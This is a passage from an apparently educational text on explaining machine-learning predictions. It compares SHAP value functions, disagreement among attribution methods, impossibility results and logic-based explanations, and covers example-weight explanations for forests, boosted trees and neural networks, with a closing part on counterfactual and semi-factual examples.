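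Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each rule suits a different purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They then ranked each applicant's features by score and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional scores than with conditional ones. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what replacing the value with the average removes. Still, the result shows why an applicant who wants a different decision from this model should not receive conditional scores, which can assign nonzero scores to features the model doesn't use.

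To illustrate the conditional rule, Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because the conditional rule also gives credit to correlated genes that the lasso dropped. They could also get this benefit by replacing the lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, so that interventional scores reflected the correlations too.

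The conditional rule can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a feature it doesn't use. Chen and colleagues modeled five-year mortality with data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index scored 0 under the interventional rule but well above 0 under the conditional rule, because it correlates with the features the model did use. An auditor would want to know about this kind of dependence if the omitted feature were ethnicity, though Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis could also reveal it. They recommend the interventional rule for most explanations of a model, and the evidence supports them.

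### When methods disagree

With so many choices open, different methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy travelling in second class, it gave a survival probability of 0.96. The methods explained this as follows:

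| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down, class before age | Break Down, age before class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

Every feature gets a positive score from one method and a negative score from another. The two Break Down columns come from the same method with the features in a different order, and they differ because age and ticket class interact. Travelling in second class lowers the survival probability for a male passenger of unknown age but raises it for a small boy, because many children in third class died. A single score for ticket class mixes these two effects. Gosiewska and Biecek therefore developed a version of Break Down that detects interacting pairs of features and gives each pair one score.

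Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such conflicts are. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, by which they meant that the most important features differed, came in a different order, or had different signs. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

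Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two of them are feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which counts only the shared features that also hold the same position. They compared six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods) on four datasets. For a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a classifier of news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of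 0.001 when scoring pixels.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because each method then approximates the model badly in its own way. Their data also fit, at least in part, the simpler account that the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and both measure rates of change. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, and both measure contributions. Methods from different pairs disagreed. The house model shows the same split, although it contains no approximation. Its gradient at the subject is 2.5 for size and 40 for the park, so the park ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives 45 for size and 35 for the park, so size ranks first. Both rankings are correct, since the first compares rates of change and the second compares contributions.

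Practitioners seldom settled disagreements this way. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought two explanations conflicted, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of deciding, and two measured how well the explanations fitted the model. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because it prevents explanations from revealing that a model works in an unexpected way.

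*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanation methods agree more, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare users a confusing choice between methods, but the agreed scores still wouldn't suit every question, as the next result shows.

### Inferring what happens if a feature changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from complete and linear methods cannot, in general, be used to predict how the output would respond to a change. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap, and linear if, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. People often use scores to make such predictions, taking a positive score for income as a sign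 that earning more would help a loan application, or a score of zero as a sign that a feature can safely be ignored.

Suppose, for example, that two models predict house prices from size alone, and both predict 200 for 60 square metres and 250 for 80. In the first, the price rises steadily by 2.5 per square metre. In the second, it climbs to 270 at 75 square metres and then falls by 4 per square metre. If the subject is the 80-square-metre house and the reference is the 60-square-metre one, completeness requires a score of 50 for size in both models. But adding five square metres to the subject raises the prediction by 12.5 in the first model and lowers it by 20 in the second. The score depends on the model's prediction at the reference, which may be far from the subject, while the question is only about how the model behaves near the subject.

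Bilodeau and colleagues make this general by treating the user as someone who performs a statistical test. The user sees only the scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the subject, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Specificity is the probability of a correct decision when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity the probability when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores,

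specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin reaches 0.5 on both, so nobody can guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the subject and the reference includes values outside that region. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the subject with suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Then, for any behaviour near the subject and any score, some model has both, just as the two price models have opposite slopes but the same score of 50.

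Because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, a few bad cases are enough to break it, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the bad cases are rare. For the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, they showed that under a mild condition on the reference the score's sign gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, varied single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

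Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what users can infer from scores that satisfy them. It leaves open several ways to learn how a model responds:

- If the model is linear, its scores do reveal the direction of every effect.
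- For extremely small changes, the gradient is reliable.
- For larger changes, the user can run the model on changed inputs. In one example of Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a model responded to ten features, with no false alarms, provided its output could not change too steeply.

The theorem also does not make the 45 and 35 for the house wrong as a division of the gap. Running the model on changed inputs can also find counterfactual instances, which a later section covers.

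*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds an impossibility result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features together avoids the problem. Gosiewska and Biecek use a more limited form of this approach, scoring pairs of features.

### Sets of feature values instead of scores

Some researchers in formal logic object more radically that Shapley scores can rank features that do not matter above features that do. They explain a prediction with sets of feature values. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) define these sets in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* as follows.

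An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Minimal means that no smaller part of the set is enough. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation.

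Their example has two yes-or-no features, here called A and B, and the subject has the value 1 for both:

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the subject) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When A is 1, the output is 1 whatever B is, so {A = 1} is the only abductive explanation. Changing A changes the output and changing B does not, so {A} is the only contrastive explanation. A is therefore relevant and B is irrelevant. But with all four rows equally likely, A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 0.25. The average output is 0.75, rising to 1 if only A is known and to 1.25 if only B is known. A adds 0.25 when it comes first and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, which averages to 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, which averages to 0.25.

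The features in this example are independent, so the scores are the same under interventional and conditional rules, but they do depend on the reference. Compared with the row where both features are 0, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. Compared with the row where only B is 1, A scores −0.5 and B scores 0. Both features score 0 against the remaining two rows. A's overall score of zero is therefore an average of contributions that cancel, as happened with size when the subject was compared with a smaller and a larger house. B gets credit because it would make a large difference in the model if A were 0, even though changing B alone would not change the subject's prediction.

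The group has produced many such cases. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can even have the largest score, and constructs examples of misleading scores for continuous models whose output never changes too steeply. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers two possible objections. One is that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and the paper replies that it tests the well-established one. The other is that the examples are small and artificial, and it replies that counterexamples exist for arbitrarily many classifiers. These results do not establish how often the problem arises in models that people actually train.

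Their diagnosis has become more specific. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", because the formula counts some sets of features that it should exclude. *The Explanation Game* (2025) places the fault in the value function and keeps the Shapley formula. It sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the values in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. In general, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the method also works for outputs that are categories instead of numbers.

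The repaired scores lose information, however. If any change in price counts as a different prediction, the house has one abductive explanation, which contains both its size and its park. Each feature then scores ½, so the scores no longer show the difference between 45 and 35 or give amounts in euros. With complex models, it is also hard to decide whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. For such models, the group's program, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of instances, so the guarantee may fail on an untested one.

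Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. Average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits, though they report "essentially no correlation". Low overlap shows only that the two programs measure different things.

Defenders of SHAP have tended to point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge the limitations but cite SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and its role in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply, fairly, that popularity cannot establish rigour. A better defence is Chen and colleagues' argument that the value function should depend on the purpose. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it disagrees with relevance in the logical sense, but a reader who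 wants to know why an output differs from the average is asking a different question. The objection still holds when readers take a score of 0 to mean that a feature made no difference to the prediction, as many do.

### Salient features and informative ones

Researchers also use scores to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the target in the training data for reasons that will not hold elsewhere. In a well-known case from 2019, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark, which led researchers to find that a classifier of horses and cars relied on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether such highlighting shows what a model has learned.

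One experiment used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to make three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first set learned to use the watermark. The probability that they scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat was 0.92 on test images with the same watermark proportions, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

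Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test images with and without the watermark. The methods included Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network layer by layer. The watermark stood out in all the models, even those that had never seen one in training. If attributions tracked information, it should have stood out mainly in models that had learned to use it. Its presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, and whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The attribution maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all. The watermark also received much less importance when the researchers coded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones.

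The scores in this experiment may still have been faithful to the models. The models trained without watermarks did slightly worse on images that had them (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark probably affected some of their outputs. But a high score for an area does not show that the model learned that this area indicates a dog. To test for a shortcut, a developer can remove the watermark from the images and see whether the predictions change systematically towards "cat".

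Even a faithful score can point to a feature that by itself carries no information about the target. Suppose a disease depends on body weight, and a clinic weighs patients in their clothes and records the weight of the clothes separately. The best model subtracts the clothing weight from the scale reading to get body weight, so clothing weight gets a score even though it is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. The score describes the model correctly, but a doctor who took clothing weight for a risk factor would be wrong.

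### Predictive and causal attribution

A feature can also be informative and still be useless as a target for action. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, distinguish predictive attribution, which concerns whether a feature helps a model predict the outcome, from causal attribution, which concerns whether changing the feature in the world would change the outcome. They measure the latter as

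Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

Here Y is the real outcome, and "do" means that someone sets the feature, after rescaling, to one standard deviation above or below its average. The interventional value function also involves setting values, but these are the model's inputs, and the effect is measured on the model's output. The function alone therefore gives no information about Δᵢ.

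The two kinds of attribution can differ in either direction. If a table of house sales includes the purchase tax, a model will rely on it heavily because the tax depends on the price, but raising the tax would not make the house more valuable. Insulating a house, on the other hand, may raise its price entirely by improving its energy rating. A model that has the rating can ignore the insulation, which then scores close to zero even though it is what an owner should change. In simulated versions of both cases, Flaxman and colleagues found that SHAP scores correctly reflected what the model used, and were therefore misleading about what to change.

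Their own method estimates Δᵢ directly from a table, without explaining any model. They generated many artificial tables from known causal structures and trained a neural network to predict the effects from the tables alone. On new artificial tables, the correlation between predicted and true effects ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, and was lowest when a hidden variable influenced both a feature and the outcome. The limit that Oh and Jin describe still applies. When several causal structures could have produced the same table, the network returns an average of their effects, weighted by how common each structure was in its training data, so its estimates depend on the causal assumptions used to generate that data.

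### What to state with a score

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish scores. It builds on five choices, not all of which arise for every method:

| Choice | Question to answer | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP and its variants |
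| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients, among others |
| Path | Which inputs lie between reference and subject? | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which changed copies count as close? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes backwards through the network? | layer-wise relevance propagation |

SHAP scores also depend on the reference, as the house example showed. Readers need to know which output the scores divide, since a probability and its logarithm give different numbers. If the scores are estimates, readers also need to know how large the sampling error is. A complete statement for the subject house would be: "These are exact Shapley values for the predicted price, in thousands of euros. The reference is a 60-square-metre house with no park nearby, and its values replace those of absent features. Size contributed 45 and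 the park 35. These scores do not give the effect of changing either one, in the model or in the housing market."

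## Writing a prediction as a weighted sum of training labels

Feature scores divide a prediction among the columns of the data table. Some models also allow an exact division among the rows. The prediction for a subject x is then

f(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N·y_N

where yⱼ is the label of training instance j (the recorded value of its target) and wⱼ is its example weight. The weights depend on x, so every subject has its own list.

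In a k-nearest-neighbour model, the k training instances closest to the subject each have a weight of 1/k, and all others have a weight of 0. If k is 2 and the nearest neighbours are the houses that sold for 246 and 255, the prediction is ½·246 + ½·255 = 250.5. The same method works for categories. If past loans are labelled 1 when the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise, the weighted sum is the predicted probability of repayment. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) presents k-nearest neighbours as a special case of a kernel smoother, in which each training instance's weight is its closeness to the subject divided by the sum of the closeness values for all training instances. With most kernels, the weight falls gradually with distance instead of dropping to 0 after the k-th neighbour.

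Linear regression has exact example weights too, although its formula contains no training instances. Least squares computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the training labels, so every prediction is also a weighted sum of those labels. Suppose a regression on size alone has three training houses, of 60, 70 and 80 square metres. For a new house of 80 square metres, their weights are −1/6, 1/3 and 5/6. The first weight is negative because a higher price for the smallest house would flatten the fitted line and lower its right-hand end.

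### Random forests

A regression tree sorts houses by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the size exceeds 75 square metres. Each series of answers ends in a leaf, and the tree predicts the average price of the training houses in the subject's leaf. If the leaf holds m training houses, each has a share of 1/m. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so a training house's weight is its average share of the leaves into which the subject falls:

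wⱼ = (1/T) · Σₜ sⱼₜ

Here T is the number of trees, and sⱼₜ is house j's share of the subject's leaf in tree t, or 0 if j is in a different leaf.

For example, a forest might have two trees, each grown on all the houses. The subject's leaf holds houses A and B in the first tree, and B and C in the second.

| House | Price | Share in tree 1 | Share in tree 2 | Weight | Weight × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
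| A | 240 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 60 |
| B | 250 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 125 |
| C | 260 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 65 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 250 |

The trees predict 245 and 255, and their average is also 250.

Other weights would also give 250, such as 1/3 for each house or 1 for B alone. But only 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 would match the forest whatever the houses had sold for, provided the trees kept the same leaves. Under that condition, each weight is how much the prediction changes per unit change in that house's price. For example, if A had sold for 20 more, the forest would have predicted 5 more.

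The division requires no rule for absent features, and it covers the whole prediction rather than only its difference from a reference price. Because the weights add up to 1, that difference can also be divided among the training examples. With a reference price of 170, A contributes ¼·(240 − 170) = 17.5, B contributes 40 and C contributes 22.5, for a total difference of 80.

Most forests grow each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training table, so a house can appear several times in one tree's sample and be missing from another's. Each appearance counts toward the house's share, so a house that accounts for two of the five entries in a leaf has a share of 2/5. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves a matching result for predictions about the training instances, when the forest predicts each instance using only the trees whose samples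 left it out.

### How many examples a forest uses

Meinshausen showed in 2006 that a forest's predictions have this form. Boström (2023), in *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, used the weights as explanations and counted how many training instances had a weight above zero. The main dataset records how 4,200 chemical compounds distribute themselves between water and octanol, an oily alcohol. Boström described each compound by 1,024 yes-or-no features and trained forests for three tasks. The first was to predict the measured value, the second to predict which of ten equally wide ranges it fell into, and the third to predict whether it was at least average. Ten-fold cross-validation, in which every compound serves once as a test case, gave these average numbers of examples per prediction:

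| Task | 100 trees | 1,500 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Measured value (regression) | 53.6 | 322.5 |
| Ten ranges | 123.7 | 820.7 |
| At least average or not (binary) | 566.3 | 2,050.3 |

The numbers differ so much between tasks because the leaves differ in size. A tree stops splitting a leaf once all the training labels in it are the same. With two possible labels, this often happens while the leaf still holds many compounds, but with measured values it usually doesn't happen until only one or a few are left.

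The additional trees hardly improved the predictions. In regression, the root mean squared error fell only from 0.852 to 0.844. Requiring at least 30 compounds in each leaf raised the error to 0.992 and the number of examples to 978. As the training set grew from 500 to 3,500 compounds, the number of examples fell from 62 to 54 in regression but rose from 307 to 561 in binary classification.

Few people could make sense of 566 compounds, so Boström changed how the forest predicts. One version keeps only the k instances with the largest weights. The other adds instances, starting with the largest weight, until their weights reach a chosen total. Both rescale the kept weights to add up to 1. In the house example, a total of 0.7 would require B and one other house. If that house is A, the weights become 2/3 for B and 1/3 for A, and the prediction falls from 250 to about 246.7.

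For the compounds, Boström tested this on a regression forest with 500 trees and 8,192 features. The full forest used 137.5 examples on average and had an error of 0.796. Using only the top 15 examples gave the same error, using the top five raised it to 0.822, and using the top one raised it to 0.988. Keeping 70% of the weight took about 31 examples and gave an error of 0.792. The reduction was larger on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The full forest used 5,847 images per prediction and classified 97.2% of digits correctly. It classified 97.4% correctly with only the top ten images and 98.4% with the top 50.

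These short lists explain the trimmed forest exactly, but they would explain the original forest poorly, because the top ten images had only 4.8% of its total weight. A developer who wants to give users ten examples that fully account for a prediction therefore has to make that prediction with the trimmed forest.

The examples also help a reader judge how far to trust a prediction. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, prices of 150, 250 and 350 give the same prediction of 250 as prices of 240, 250 and 260, but the first set is a much weaker reason to expect a sale near 250. Rosaler, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities*, tested a related measure on a forest that estimates the prices of US corporate bonds. For each new trade, they averaged the forest's errors on the training trades, using the example weights. When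 this average was high, the forest's error on the new trade tended to be high too. In one case where the prediction was far off, the weighted error was 36.67, about twice the average of 18.27 for the whole training set, a warning that feature scores alone would not have given.

### Boosted trees and negative weights

Gradient boosting also adds up the outputs of many trees, but it grows them in sequence. It starts from the average label, and each new tree predicts the residuals, which are the errors that remain. In *AXIL*, Geertsema and Lu (2023) proved that the predictions are still exact weighted sums of the labels if training minimises squared error and the leaves stay fixed. This is because each residual is a label minus a weighted sum of labels, so averaging residuals gives another weighted sum of labels.

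Unlike in a forest, some of the weights can be negative. Suppose the training table contains only A, B and C. The first tree puts A and B in one leaf and C in the other, and the second tree separates A from B and C. A new house falls into C's leaf in the first tree and into the leaf of B and C in the second. Its prediction starts at the average of 250. The first tree adds C's residual of 10, which makes 260. The model's prediction for B is now 245, so B has a residual of 5 and C has one of 0, and the second tree adds their average of 2.5. The result is

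262.5 = −¼·240 + ¼·250 + 1·260

A's weight is negative because a higher price for A would have raised the first tree's prediction for B, leaving a smaller residual for the second tree to add. The prediction is higher than all three prices, which is impossible for an average with no negative weights. In practice, the software multiplies each tree's addition by a learning rate, such as 0.1, but the principle is the same.

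Computing the weights is practical even for large tables. Geertsema and Lu obtained exact weights for ten predictions in about two minutes, with 100 trees and ten million training rows. However, the method depends on squared error. Boosted classifiers usually start from the log-odds of the average label, which are not a weighted sum of labels, so in general their predictions have no exact weights. Predictions from forest classifiers do have exact weights, because forests only average labels.

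### Neural networks

Geertsema and Lu also proved that ordinary neural networks have no fixed example weights. Changing one training label changes what the hidden layers learn, which changes the weights on the other labels.

Tabular foundation models are networks that take a whole table of labelled instances as input and predict the label of a new one without further training. Their parameters stay fixed when a label changes, but their example weights can still change. In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) explain that a model could discount an unusually high house price when it stands alone but give it more weight when nearby houses were expensive too. After correcting for the models' rescaling of all labels to a common mean and spread, they found that in all five public models they tested, the model's sensitivity to one label changed when another label changed.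 Untrained copies of the same networks showed much less of this interaction, so it comes mostly from training.

Explaining a neural network by its training instances therefore requires dividing some other quantity or using a different model.

**Representer points.** The method of Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, divides the score that a network computes for a category just before converting scores into probabilities. The earlier layers turn an instance x into a list of numbers h(x), and the last layer multiplies these by its own weights θ to get the score s(x) = θ·h(x). Yeh and colleagues add a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, which discourages large values of θ. When training has converged, the effects of the loss and the penalty on θ cancel out:

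(1/n) · Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂θ + 2λθ = 0

Here n is the number of training instances and Lᵢ is the loss on instance i. Solving for θ gives θ = Σᵢ αᵢ·h(xᵢ), where αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · ∂Lᵢ/∂s(xᵢ). Substituting this into the score gives

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · [ h(xᵢ)·h(x) ]

The product in brackets measures how similar the network's internal representations of the two instances are. The factor αᵢ, which is not a label, is large when changing the score of instance i would still reduce the loss considerably, which usually means that the network fits this instance badly. Similarity to instance i raises the subject's score for the category if αᵢ is positive and lowers it if αᵢ is negative. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, later showed that many example-based methods multiply a training instance's general importance by its similarity to the subject, and that no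 other form satisfies a certain set of axioms.

The negative terms can reveal problems in the data. Yeh and colleagues studied a classifier of animal photographs that mistook 12 of 181 antelopes for deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that lowered the antelope score most. Each image showed antelopes with a larger animal, such as an elephant or zebra, but was labeled only with the larger animal.

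If developers trained the network with the penalty until it converged, the division is exact for the original network's scores. For an existing network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation between the old and new outputs was almost 1, but *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) objects that the explained model is still a replacement. In both cases the division covers only the last layer, so αᵢ does not include a training instance's effect on the earlier layers that compute h.

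Developers can also build a network designed to average training labels. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (Card, Zhang and Smith, 2019) replaces the final step of a standard classifier with a kernel smoother. The network maps each instance x to a list of numbers h(x), and the prediction for x weights the label of training instance xᵢ in proportion to exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²). During training, the model predicts each instance from the others in the same small batch, so it learns to place instances with the same label close together.

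On eight of nine datasets of tables, images and texts, the model's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of that of a standard classifier of the same size. On the ninth it was 1.4 points lower. The ten nearest training instances alone gave the same label as the full model in 77% to 99% of test cases, depending on the dataset. The full list of weights explains the model that makes the prediction, with no approximation. But it does not explain a standard network the developer may already have, because this model has to be trained separately.

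Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 hides how far away the neighbours are. Card and colleagues show a picture of wide-legged trousers that the model classified correctly. Most trousers in the training data had narrow legs, so even the closest training images had very low weights before rescaling. A reader who saw only the rescaled weights would miss this reason for caution.

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) fit a simple model to the representations from a trained network's second-to-last layer, and use that model to make the predictions. The simple model can be k-nearest neighbours, a decision tree, or a clustering method that gives each subject the label of the nearest cluster. They tested this with three language models on two tasks, detecting toxic statements and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In most combinations accuracy changed by less than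 1%, and the largest drop was 2.8%.

Su and colleagues state that these explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network, whose predictions can differ from the wrapper's. They also describe a trade-off that Boström's trimmed forests illustrate. A model can use many examples and show them all, which is faithful but overwhelming. It can use many and show only a few, which leaves out part of the basis for the prediction. Or it can use only a few and show them all, which may make it less accurate.

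In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) fit k-nearest neighbours to a layer of the developer's choice and give each neighbour a weight of 1/k. They tested all 20 convolutional layers of the image network ResNet18 on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. The choice of layer affected accuracy much more than the number of neighbours did. For digits and clothing, the middle layers worked best and often beat the network itself. For CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 roughly matched the network, but accuracy dropped sharply at layer 15.

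The examples changed with the layer too. For a picture of a blue car, the first layers retrieved images with similar colours, the middle layers retrieved cars with similar bonnets and headlights, and the deepest layers retrieved vehicles that sometimes looked quite different. Dong and colleagues suggest that these examples give some insight into how ResNet18 classifies images. The examples show which images each layer represents as similar, but the weights explain the neighbour classifier that replaced the original network. The original network stayed the same when the neighbours at layer 15 gave worse predictions.

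### What the weights take as given

An example weight measures how much a label counted, but doesn't explain why. B has half the weight in the forest because it shares the subject's leaf in both trees. To find out why it shares those leaves, a reader has to look at how the trees split on size, parks and other features. Card and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their networks, where the reasons behind the weights are harder to find.

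When the training examples are images, their weights cannot show which of their shared features affected the prediction. Dong and colleagues noticed that six of the ten neighbours of the blue car were blue, and took this as a sign that colour contributed to the classification. It may have, but the pictures had many other things in common. Changing the car's colour and running the model again would test whether colour mattered. The next section discusses the choice of a similarity measure.

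The weights also do not show the effect of removing an example. A contributes 60 to the forest's prediction of 250, but deleting A would not lower the prediction to 190. If the trees' questions stay the same, B is alone in the first leaf and its weight rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The trees then predict 250 and 255, so the forest's prediction rises to 252.5. Growing the trees again without A could also change the questions, and therefore the prediction.

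Neural representations raise the same problem. Su and colleagues searched for sets of training examples whose removal would change a wrapper's decision. With k-nearest neighbours, they found such a set for every test case, and the median size for toxic statements was 211 examples. But the network had learned its representation from those examples, and Su and colleagues left the representation unchanged when they removed them. Retraining the network without the examples might have led to a different decision.

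Large weights can still be a useful guide to which examples matter. Geertsema and Lu tested this for boosted trees on 20 datasets. For each prediction, they removed up to 2% of the training rows, starting with those whose weights were furthest from zero, and retrained the model. On 14 of the datasets, this changed the predictions more on average than removing the rows that rival methods ranked highest. On Titanic passenger data, the average change was 14.0, compared with 9.8 for the best rival and 1.3 for rows chosen at random. However, Geertsema and Lu stress that a weight measures how sensitive the prediction is to a row's label while the trees stay fixed, and does not estimate the effect of removing the row.

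## Explaining with neighbours, counterfactuals and prototypes

Only some models have exact example weights, but for any model, a method can choose instances by where they lie relative to the subject and the decision boundary. This boundary separates inputs that get different outputs. The house model predicts a number, so it has no boundary until someone sets a threshold. Suppose a property website puts houses with a predicted price of 230 or more in an upper band and all others in a lower band. The boundary is at 72 square metres for houses near a park and at 90 for the rest. The subject has 80 square metres and a park nearby, so it is in the upper band.

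A reader learns different things from a training instance depending on how far it is from the subject and whether the model gives both the same output. One training instance is a house of 73 square metres near a park, for which the model predicts 232.5. For a subject of 74 square metres near a park, it would be a similar case with the same outcome. For a subject of 71 square metres, whose prediction is 227.5, it would be a counterfactual, showing that two more square metres are enough to reach the upper band. For the actual subject, it is a semi-factual, an instance that differs noticeably from the subject but gets the same output, and it shows that the subject could be seven square metres smaller and stay in the upper band.

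### Similar examples, counterfactuals and semi-factuals

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) defines each kind of example by a search through the training data. Let h(x) be the category the model assigns to an input x, and let dist be a measure of distance.

- A similar example is the instance x′ that minimises dist(x, x′).
- A counterfactual minimises dist(x, x′) among the instances with h(x′) ≠ h(x).
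- A semi-factual maximises dist(x, x′) among the instances with h(x′) = h(x).

Taken literally, the last rule would pick the largest house near a park, but it isn't useful to know that the subject would still be in the upper band with 400 square metres. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should lie close to the boundary and in the direction of the nearest counterfactual. KLEOR, an early method by Cummins and Bridge, looks for instances between the subject and its nearest neighbour from another class. If that neighbour is a 70-square-metre house near a park, the 73-square-metre house is a good choice, and together they show that the boundary lies between 70 and 73 square metres. This inference can fail with a more complicated model, because a line between two instances may cross the boundary several times.

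The rule for choosing similar examples does not use the model's output. If the subject is close to the boundary, the nearest house may be in the other band, which would confuse a reader who expected the example to support the prediction. Some methods therefore search only among instances with the same output as the subject.

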